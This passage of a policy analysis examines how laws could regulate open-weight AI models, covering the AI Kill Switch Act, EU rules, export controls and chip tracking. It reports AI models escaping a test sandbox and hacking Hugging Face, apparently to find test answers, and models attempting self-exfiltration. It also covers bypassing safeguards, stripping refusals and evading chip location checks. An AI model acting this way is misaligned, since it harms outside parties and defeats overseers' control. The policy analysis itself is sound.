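Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein apply the same reasoning to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model could not reasonably be expected to help cause mass casualties or to take precautions against misuse. Developers probably could not take those precautions after publishing the weights. The three lawyers compare the requirement to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They think the law would have been vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if officials had rejected certificates without reading them or deliberately set a standard that no developer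 could meet.

Under *Junger*, models that are already public could be evidence against a ban. If Congress forbade an American company to publish a model weaker than K3, the company could argue that the ban would not reduce any harm "in a direct and material way", because people who wanted to misuse such a model could download K3. Richey refused to consider this argument from Karn, but the Sixth Circuit's test seems to require a judge to consider it. The argument would be weak for the first open model able to help make a biological weapon, since people could not download an equivalent. Each foreign release could make it harder for the U.S. government to justify restricting weaker American models, though a judge who shared Richey's deference on national security might still side with the government.

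The government could also seek an emergency order against a single release. The Supreme Court has suggested that national security can justify stopping publication in advance, but the standard Fletcher quoted is that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government would have trouble meeting that standard with a laboratory test showing that a model might help a novice make a virus.

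In 1979, a judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information, which left the order with nothing to protect, and the government dropped the case.

*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. Paradis favors strict scrutiny but notes that national-security laws sometimes survive it. A rule limited to models that fail a published test for catastrophic abilities would have a much better chance of surviving than a general ban on open weights.

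### Outside the United States

The First Amendment does not bind other governments. Paradis describes the European Union's AI Act as restricting the spread of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", while Japan had so far relied on guidelines. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but lets governments limit it by law when necessary for purposes such as national security or preventing crime. A European court would probably focus less on whether weights are speech than on whether the restriction was proportionate.

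China's rules require AI systems to follow "socialist core values", and officials vet models before companies offer them to the public. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI is unlikely to persuade a Chinese court to overturn an order not to publish. China's government therefore has the most freedom to forbid publication, and Chinese companies release the strongest open models. An American ban would be easier to challenge, and the models it stopped would be weaker.

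## How shutdown and access mandates treat open weights

An American law against publishing model weights would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids that problem because it would let anyone publish weights. Its duties would apply to large companies that run models for other people. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917.

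### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 90 days of the bill becoming law. In the draft that Lieu prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives, dated July 13, a covered company would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference, so that the model no longer produces output
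- end users' access to the model
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the model down

The power to suspend accounts is the most precise of these powers and also the broadest, since it covers people who may be about to break the law or only the company's terms of service. CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance if a hospital or a power company depended on the model.

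Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. It also covers loss of control, where a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

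After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records so that investigators could examine them. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary didn't respond for five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

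### Three ways of running a model

A company has to meet several tests before any of this applies. The computing used to develop the model must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must run the model, or a system that contains it, and offer it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

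| | American lab's hosted model | American cloud company serving Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 on a private server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million of computing | Yes, for the largest models | Probably not | Probably not |
| Offered to others as a service | Yes | Yes | No |
| $500 million in revenue the year before | Yes, for an established product | Very unlikely | No |
| Who can turn it off | The lab | The cloud company, on its own servers | The server's owner |

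The bill is aimed at labs that host their own models, but it may miss their newest ones. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model launched in July 2026 would have earned nothing in 2025, so the bill wouldn't cover it until January 2027, when its developer might already be replacing it. CISA could avoid this by treating ChatGPT or Claude as one continuing product, and the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

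The computing test also weakens as chips get cheaper. Based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computation involved, training GPT-5 would cost about $120 million at $2 per chip-hour. At $1.60, the same training run would cost just under $100 million, and the law would not cover GPT-5.

Kimi K3 would probably fall below the bill's computing threshold, since its main training run would cost only about $35 million at $2 an hour. The hourly price would have to reach about $5.70 for that run to cross the threshold. CISA might reach a higher total by counting Moonshot AI's later training and failed experiments, because the bill refers to all the computing used to develop a system.

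A cloud company serving K3 would also struggle to earn $500 million a year from it. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, that would take 33 trillion output tokens a year, or about 91 billion a day, though charges for input would lower that somewhat. Several providers share that business. If one did grow large enough, it could comply easily because it controls the servers and the accounts, but its customers could then move to another host.

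The bill would not apply to a firm that runs K3 only for its own staff, however much the firm earned, because the firm doesn't offer the model to anyone else. Moonshot would not be responsible for that copy either, because offering a file for download is hardly "similar" to a hosted service. If Moonshot's own paid service ever met the thresholds, its shutdown switch would work only on that service.

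The AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for non-commercial use would make little difference, since someone who gives a model away would rarely meet the revenue test anyway. But the Act would not cover someone who released a model for free, as Phil Zimmermann did with PGP, whereas the House Intelligence Committee's 1997 encryption bill would have banned giving PGP away.

### Why Lieu left out open weights

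In an August interview posted by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said he left out open-weight models because the government can't work with a company to fix a model once people have downloaded it and can change it however they want. He did not rule out making open-weight models "part of the alert system" later. If he meant the duty to report incidents, a publisher could tell the government that someone's copy had caused harm, though it couldn't shut the copy down.

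Lieu is right about publishers, but his reason doesn't apply to companies that host other people's open models. Amazon or any other host can cut off a customer using K3 on its servers as easily as OpenAI can cut off one of its own customers. The dollar thresholds exclude these hosts, but Congress could change the thresholds.

CISA could perhaps also extend the shutdown rule to open weights. When it revises the definitions, it must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The clause doesn't specify whether open weights are a reason to cover a model or to exempt it. Officials could cite it to cover the large hosts, which would be a fairly modest change. If they tried to hold an American publisher responsible for downloaded copies, the publisher could comply only by not publishing, so the rule would become a publication ban. Such a rule would be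 vulnerable even without a First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in short clauses.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two incidents as reasons for the bill: the US government's action in June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Both incidents involved only closed models.

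OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out complicated cyberattacks. The models escaped the restricted test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's working systems, apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) identifies the models as OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released.

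This incident became the main argument for the bill but probably did not inspire it. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI identified its models' involvement on July 21.

The bill might not have applied to the break-in. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) notes that the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and an unreleased model has no customers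 and therefore no revenue to count.

Some exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every example might test less. But the exclusion should end when a test starts affecting outsiders. By early August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, so the known break-ins by closed models have tended to happen during testing.

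A legal duty to have a switch may also have done little to help Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the models itself and could presumably have stopped them at any time, but it first had to notice what they were doing. The reporting duty might be more useful here than the switch, at least for preventing the next incident.

### Where the bill stands

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill might then have a better chance, because Democrats will control the House and they elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post on November 18.

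The Senate has its own version, the AI Emergency Button Act, from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. In mid-September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it, warning that Congress could kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology, as Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* reports. His objection is little evidence of how other senators would vote, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes senators of both parties as expecting none of that month's AI bills to move. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

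The industry was less of an obstacle than it had been to key escrow. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called that month for slower development, and on September 29 leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count the accord among the voluntary measures that went ahead while binding ones stalled.

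### California's earlier attempt

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also had a shutdown clause, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. An early draft worried open-source developers because it seemed to require control over copies that other people were running. The final text limited the duty to training, and to models and altered versions "controlled by a developer". The clause therefore did not cover downloaded copies, much as Lieu's bill does not.

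SB 1047 would have put a different kind of pressure on open weights by requiring developers to take reasonable care that their models would not help cause a catastrophe, even after other people had altered them. Only someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would have taken over that responsibility, as the developer of a new model. Since fine-tuning can strip out refusals for far less, the original developer would have had to consider the stripped version before publishing the weights.

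The bill also imposed a shutdown duty on data centres, which Lieu's does not. Operators had to be able to cut off customers who were using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10²⁶ operations. The 32 chips that Hyperstack used to run K3 would need about 330 years to perform that many. The clause was aimed at people training new models and would not have applied to someone running a downloaded one.

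In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. K3 is a better example than any model he could have cited in 2024, because its main training run appears to fall below both of SB 1047's thresholds, one for computing and one for cost ($100 million). Lieu's bill uses the same cost threshold.

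### Duties before release in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on whoever puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including from abroad. It excuses open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not from having a copyright policy or publishing a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. K3, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵, is over that line although it is under both American thresholds. Moonshot would therefore have to test K3 for serious dangers, reduce those it found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. (Theft is not much of a worry when anyone can download the file.)

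Most of this work has to happen before release. Özcan and colleagues explain that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, so it encourages developers to focus on safeguards beforehand and on warning the businesses that will use the model. That is sensible, but it relies on safeguards that still work after users download the model, and trained refusals mostly don't.

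The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For a hosted model, a recall would work much like Lieu's shutdown order. For K3, Moonshot could take down its download page and close its service in Europe, but a copy already on someone's computer in Belgium would keep working. A person who modified that copy so that it no longer refused requests would not normally take on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, that generally happens only when the extra training uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

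The European Commission announced that the EU's new ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply in December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The AI Act generally forbids using a prohibited system as well as selling it, and its exemption for open-source systems does not extend to these bans. A business that downloads an open image model and runs a nudification service in Europe is therefore breaking the law, whether or not the model's developer can switch that copy off.

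This is the only one of these rules that clearly still applies once a model is running on somebody else's computer, because it requires the person running the model to stop, which they can do. The authorities still have to find that person, which is fairly easy when an app advertises for customers and hard when someone works alone at home. The Act also largely exempts individuals from its rules for users when their activity is purely personal, so such cases fall mainly under ordinary criminal law.

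### The June directive

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department showed that it could get a hosted model shut down without any AI law. It told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. As Khawam notes, this meant treating access to a hosted model as an export, even if no file left Anthropic's servers. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find security holes and show how to exploit them. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored both models, which it had disabled worldwide, Roll Call reports.

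A shutdown switch already existed, and the government had found a way to make a company use it. In an August opinion article, Lieu called the directive "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". He complained that it offered no option between inaction and a shutdown with worldwide effects. His complaint is a good argument for a law with graduated steps and a right of appeal.

However, his own bill might not have handled the case better. Under it, the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a covered incident. Researchers had found a way around a safeguard, but this had killed nobody and had not caused a $100 million loss, and Fable 5 was not out of control. The officials who acted in June would probably still have had to use export law, which the bill would not stop them from doing.

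An export order of this kind gives the government very little hold over K3, which foreigners can already download.

### Whether users moved to open weights

If officials can abruptly cut off hosted models, customers have a reason to prefer open-weight models, which nobody can take away. *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that customers turned to open models after June 12. On OpenRouter, it says, the combined usage share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, with the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek well in the lead.

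That is a large change, but most of it can't be a reaction to the directive, because June 12 came near the end of the period, with at most 18 days left. AFP gives another explanation, that closed models had been getting more expensive. Around the same time, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which came close to the best American models on several tests and was free to download. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to switch, because the service is designed to make changing models easy.

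The figures also don't show people running their own copies. Someone who switches from Claude to DeepSeek on OpenRouter is still using a model on a company's servers. Anthropic can no longer cut that person off, but the company running the servers can.

AFP's interviews are more directly about June. Haitham Mengad, whose start-up makes AI music tools, said that losing Fable had been a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, said that depending on one frontier model makes a product much less reliable. These are two businesspeople's reactions, and neither is quoted as saying they had moved their company to a private copy. Michels's main point was that customers now buy from several suppliers, which protects them from a shutdown without requiring open weights.

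*America Should Out-Open China*, an essay from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, describes a cable published by Reuters in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told diplomats to play down foreign worries about AI kill switches. The aim was to keep other countries from abandoning American models. The cable is evidence that U.S. officials were worried about this, but not that customers were leaving.

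Comparing downloads of large open models, or rentals of the chips to run them, in the weeks before and after June 12 would provide better evidence. Without that comparison, the directive looks like one more reason for a move already under way, and that reason weakened when Anthropic restored the models before the end of the month.

### Hugging Face and GLM 5.2

Hugging Face's own investigation of the July break-in is a much clearer case of choosing open weights because of a control. According to Coin Center, the company first tried commercial frontier models, but they refused to process the attacker's commands, the code used to exploit its systems and the traces of how the attack was directed. Safeguards have little basis for distinguishing an attacker who submits this material from a victim who does. Hugging Face then finished the work with GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so the evidence and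 the stolen passwords and keys never had to leave its systems.

This is only one company, and an unusual one, since few are better equipped to run an open model at short notice. A refusal drove it away, rather than a shutdown switch or the June directive. A hosting company could reduce the problem by loosening its safeguards for vetted customers, though this would work best if the vetting were done before an emergency.

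### Coin Center's comparison with Clipper

Coin Center calls the episode "the lesson of the first Crypto War all over again", referring to the 1990s fight over encryption. It argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to choose the Clipper chip, because strong encryption without government access already existed. It calls rules that bind defenders but not attackers "friendly fire".

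The argument works well for refusals. A hacker can use an open model with its refusals removed, while a law-abiding defender using a hosted model has to put up with them. In this case the controlled product is worse for honest users, as Clipper was for a company that didn't trust the government with its keys.

The argument works less well for a shutdown switch, which affects a defender only when someone uses it, whereas Clipper sent its extra key with every call. Coin Center could reply that the mere possibility of a shutdown is a burden, because a hospital or a foreign ministry has to plan for it. It is, but any hosted model carries that possibility. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 worldwide in June even though no law required it to have a switch. The bill would add to the risk only to the extent that it made officials more willing to order a shutdown.

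Clipper was also meant to catch people who could choose a different telephone. The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about a company losing control of its own model, and a malfunctioning model can't avoid the switch by changing suppliers. The important exception is a model that copies itself to an outside server, where the copy would be as far beyond the company's switch as a downloaded K3. The sponsors' announcement quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, as saying that advanced models have tried to do this in controlled tests. The bill does treat a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, which might give the company time to act before the copying was complete.

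### What a switch on hosted models is worth

An open-weight model can malfunction too, but the person running it can turn it off and will usually want to. If a software company gives K3 access to its systems and the model begins deleting customer records, the company can shut down the server without help from Moonshot or the government. Once the weights are published, whoever owns the machine can shut the model down, but the developer can't. This is a serious problem if the owner is a criminal, but a much smaller one if the malfunction harms the owner first.

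Leaving out open weights therefore weakens the bill less than the encryption precedent would suggest. For accidents, it makes sense to start with the companies that have the most powerful models and the most customers. Good figures on how much AI use is hosted are hard to find, but few people can run a model like K3 themselves, and even those who prefer open models often use them through a hosting company. A shutdown order to a few American laboratories would affect a very large share of the people using the most capable models.

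The bill would not require private operators to monitor their models, keep a working shutdown switch or report failures, and a small firm may be slower than OpenAI to notice a problem. This gap in oversight will grow as open models improve and more firms let them act without supervision.

The bill is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because a hacker who can rent chips can run an open-weight model instead. Suspending the hacker's account is still worth doing, since it causes delay and may force the hacker to use a model several months behind the leading ones.

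The power to order shutdowns would also become less effective if officials used it often. One interruption of less than three weeks led businesspeople to discuss alternatives. Several a year could persuade banks and foreign governments to buy their own chips, so the next order would affect fewer of them. A rule that limits shutdowns to real emergencies protects the government's leverage as well as the companies.

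For the kind of accident the bill's sponsors describe, its exclusion of testing is a bigger weakness than its failure to address downloads. Congress could narrow that exclusion without deciding how to treat open weights.

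## What governments can require after weights are public

The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply to a company that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff, and no law can recall the published weights. A government can still regulate the businesses that host or use a published model, the chips it runs on, and models not yet published.

### Hosts and business users

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, has pointed out that a government could keep companies from using or hosting unapproved models even while private downloads continued. Most companies would obey such a rule without much policing. A bank, for example, won't run software that its regulator has forbidden. Few people can run K3 themselves, so most of its American users would lose access once the cloud companies complied, though anyone with a private copy and enough chips could keep running it as before.

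Some governments have made narrower rules for their own offices. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, Texas and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices. The main worry was that the app and website send whatever an official types to servers in China. That doesn't happen when a ministry runs R1 on its own machines, so a ban on using the weights would need a different reason, such as hidden flaws or R1's stock answers about Taiwan.

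The Stack's *Open models, closed thinking* reports that by July 2026 the US administration was exploring broader measures to make Chinese open-weight models much harder to use in the United States. An OpenAI executive suggested that the government need only "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. Vague official warnings might well lead a cautious company's lawyers to recommend an American model, which would also help OpenAI sell more of its own models.

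In Anthropic's statement of July 27, Dario Amodei objected to a ban on business use. He wrote that it would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and that it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* defends a ban on distributing open models that have failed a safety assessment. Bad actors have to get the weights somewhere, and the government can enforce a ban against Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies. The article compares the ban to gun control, which does some good even though criminals break the law.

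Amodei's objection holds for a ban on business use, but a ban on hosting would hinder some criminals. Anyone with enough chips could still download K3 from a foreign website or through BitTorrent and run it. An attacker who needs a cloud company to run the model would have more difficulty. A hosting ban would therefore stop the less capable attackers, provided it came before thousands of people had copies.

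Governments could also require cloud companies to know more about their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. The rule never took effect. Its reporting requirement also covered training rather than running a model, and a customer who rents 32 chips for an afternoon to run K3 looks much like any other.

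### Sanctions on Chinese laboratories

A government can also punish the publisher. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. Z.ai has since published GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing restricts what the company can buy but doesn't affect what other people can download from it.

The Treasury could go further and forbid Americans to do any business with a laboratory. That would end the revenue-sharing agreements that Moonshot AI and Alibaba want from American hosts. It might not stop free downloads, because no money changes hands and the emergency-powers law behind most such sanctions exempts "information or informational materials". A court might have to decide whether weights qualify.

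The case for sanctions rests mostly on distillation. Amodei wants measures to deter Chinese companies from copying American models on an industrial scale, though he doesn't say that these should be sanctions. The technology companies behind NVIDIA's industry letter accept that unlawful copying is a legitimate concern, but they want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" and note that developers routinely distill their own models. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank that opposes shutting Chinese open models out of the United States, advises, "Regulate conduct, not code." Penalties for opening thousands of fraudulent accounts would fit that advice, but penalties for publishing a good model would not.

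Sanctions might even encourage open releases. A company that can't sell to Americans has less to lose by publishing its weights, and doing so would be one of the few ways left to win American users.

### Keeping chips out of China

Amodei would rather restrict chips. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. PGP is a good example of their difficulty with software. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that chips designed by American companies provided 96% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia's alone providing 67%. Many of these chips are in other countries, but a handful of companies is still far easier to regulate than everyone with a copy of K3.

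Chip controls can restrict training a model much more than running it. Under the assumptions behind the earlier $35 million estimate, K3's main training run would have needed about 17.5 million chip-hours, or some 8,000 H100s for three months. Running K3 takes 32 H100s, which fit in four servers. A smuggler can move four servers without much trouble, but 1,000 servers need a large building and a lot of electricity, and are harder to hide. So export controls can't take K3 away from anyone, though they could delay a Chinese successor and give hosted models a longer lead.

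American policy on China's access to AI chips has been inconsistent. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that China still could not make enough good AI chips and that the United States had failed to exploit this because of gaps in policy and enforcement. In January 2026 the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, while Congress discussed limiting Chinese access to chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes these as mixed signals.

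Congress may now settle some of this by law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes two bills on chip supply. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that make advanced chips, and would give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

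Distillation weakens all of this, as Amodei concedes, because it lets a company manage with fewer chips. Smuggling weakens it too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3 that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China.

### How a chip can show where it is

The usual proposal against smuggling is to make each chip report its location. Measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message is a better way to do this than GPS, which works poorly inside data centres and is easy to fake.

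A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server must satisfy

*d* ≤ *c* · *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Singapore. If a server there gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer.

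In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a 2026 article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Autumn Dorsey notes that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia H100s. A thief could defeat it by extracting the secret key and putting it in another device in Singapore. It would be easier to disconnect the chip from the internet. The lack of response would be suspicious, and officials could refuse the buyer any more chips, but the missing chip would keep working.

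The location check has little to do with open weights. It works the same way whether a chip is training a secret military model or running K3, and it gives no reason to suspect a chip that is where it should be.

### A shutdown switch in the hardware

A government that wanted to stop a private copy of K3 would need a chip that could be disabled. In one design that researchers have discussed, each chip contains a counter that runs down as the chip calculates. The manufacturer periodically sends a short message, signed with its private key, that adds time to the counter, and the chip checks the signature with a built-in public key. Without a new message the chip slows down or stops, so the owner can't avoid the control by disconnecting from the internet.

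This would restore the built-in control that is lost when weights are public. The owner could alter K3 in any way but would still need a working chip to run it. Nautilus could replace a Clipper telephone because it ran on an ordinary PC. Volunteers can't write software to replace an H100, and a factory that can make such a chip costs billions of dollars.

There are ways around this rule. Chips sold before it took effect would have no counter and would keep working for years. Huawei could sell chips without one. An expert might disable the counter, but would have to do so on every chip, whereas one person can strip the refusals from a model and post the result for everyone. People could also use laptops, which can already run fairly capable models. A government could require a counter in every laptop too, but that law would be far more intrusive than anything Congress considered for encryption.

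Knowing which chips to stop is also hard. A chip does the same sort of multiplication whether a K3 user is designing a vaccine or a weapon. It might recognise a banned model from a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Officials would usually have to learn about the misuse in some other way and then find out whose chips were involved. A switch of this kind therefore works better against a large, known data centre than against an unknown criminal.

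### Nvidia's comparison with Clipper

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, opposed all such features. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He cited the Clipper chip as a warning, arguing that its built-in access had fundamental flaws, created a central weakness for adversaries to exploit, and made users trust their systems less. He also rejected the comparison with "find my phone", because that software is optional and users control it.

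Reber may be right, but he was not a neutral witness, because Nvidia needed to reassure its customers. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. Nvidia would lose business if foreign buyers thought Washington could turn off its chips, and it has no financial reason to want fewer of them resold.

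His point about single points of failure is a strong argument against a shutdown switch. As he mentions, Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. Anyone who stole the signing key or corrupted the system that issues the messages could stop many of them at once. An emergency reserve of running time would help a hospital, but it would also help a criminal.

The history of the Clipper chip gives Reber's argument less support. He describes Clipper's flaws as letting malicious parties tamper with the system, but the well-known flaw that Matt Blaze found let users keep the encryption while blocking government access. Clipper also exposed what people said. A location check is much less intrusive because it reveals only roughly where a chip is, and it cannot switch anything off. Clipper failed largely because customers could choose other products, which is harder with AI chips.

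The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the location check is also a security risk, because attackers could use it to compromise the computers around the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, replies that chips already report their temperature and power consumption, so adding location to that data is a small change. That seems fair for a software check, although every new function that communicates with outside systems needs careful security work.

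Nvidia has since moved some way towards tracking. On November 30, 2026, it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The tool is software but mandatory for those customers, so it falls somewhere between the two things Reber contrasted.

### The Chip Security Act

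A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The bill would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it 42 to 0, according to the legislation tracker Legis1.

The bill doesn't require a shutdown switch. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate version, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to put the location requirement in place. Commerce would then work with the Defense Department to study further features, including protection against tampering and "workload verification", a way of checking what a chip is being used for. Commerce could make these features compulsory within two years of finishing the study. If anyone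 can make workload verification work, it would matter much more for open weights than the location requirement does.

The industry fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's own staff told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

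The same article says that the draft would accept inspections of data centres, statements by companies about where their chips are, or signals from the chips. The statements would be much easier to fake than the signals, because to fake a signal a smuggler might have to make a chip in Shanghai respond within 4 milliseconds as if it were in Singapore.

Congress became more interested in limiting chip exports in November, after allegations about Huang and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the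 last approval needed. Neither house had voted on the combined bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

If the bill passes, American law will for the first time require advanced AI chips to be traceable abroad. The requirement would not cover chips used in the United States, such as one in Ohio running K3.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

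Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published their letter in defence of open weights on July 24, 2026, three days before K3's weights came out. OpenAI and Google were missing at first, according to ComplexDiscovery, but joined within a day. Amazon signed later, and the list grew to more than 200 companies and organisations, though Anthropic never signed.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that closed models also fail, and that relying on a few of them would make each one a single point of failure. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it. The signatories ask the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers pay for computing.

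Like Nvidia, others among them would profit from this. Cloud companies rent out the chips, and start-ups save money on every query they don't send to Claude. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei's statement partly answered that accusation. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control.

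He disagreed about safety, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access to AI "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". He thought the opposite was at least as likely. On the second point, the letter says only that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need "models with comparable capabilities", which could be true even if open weights helped attackers more.

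### Whether wide access favours defenders

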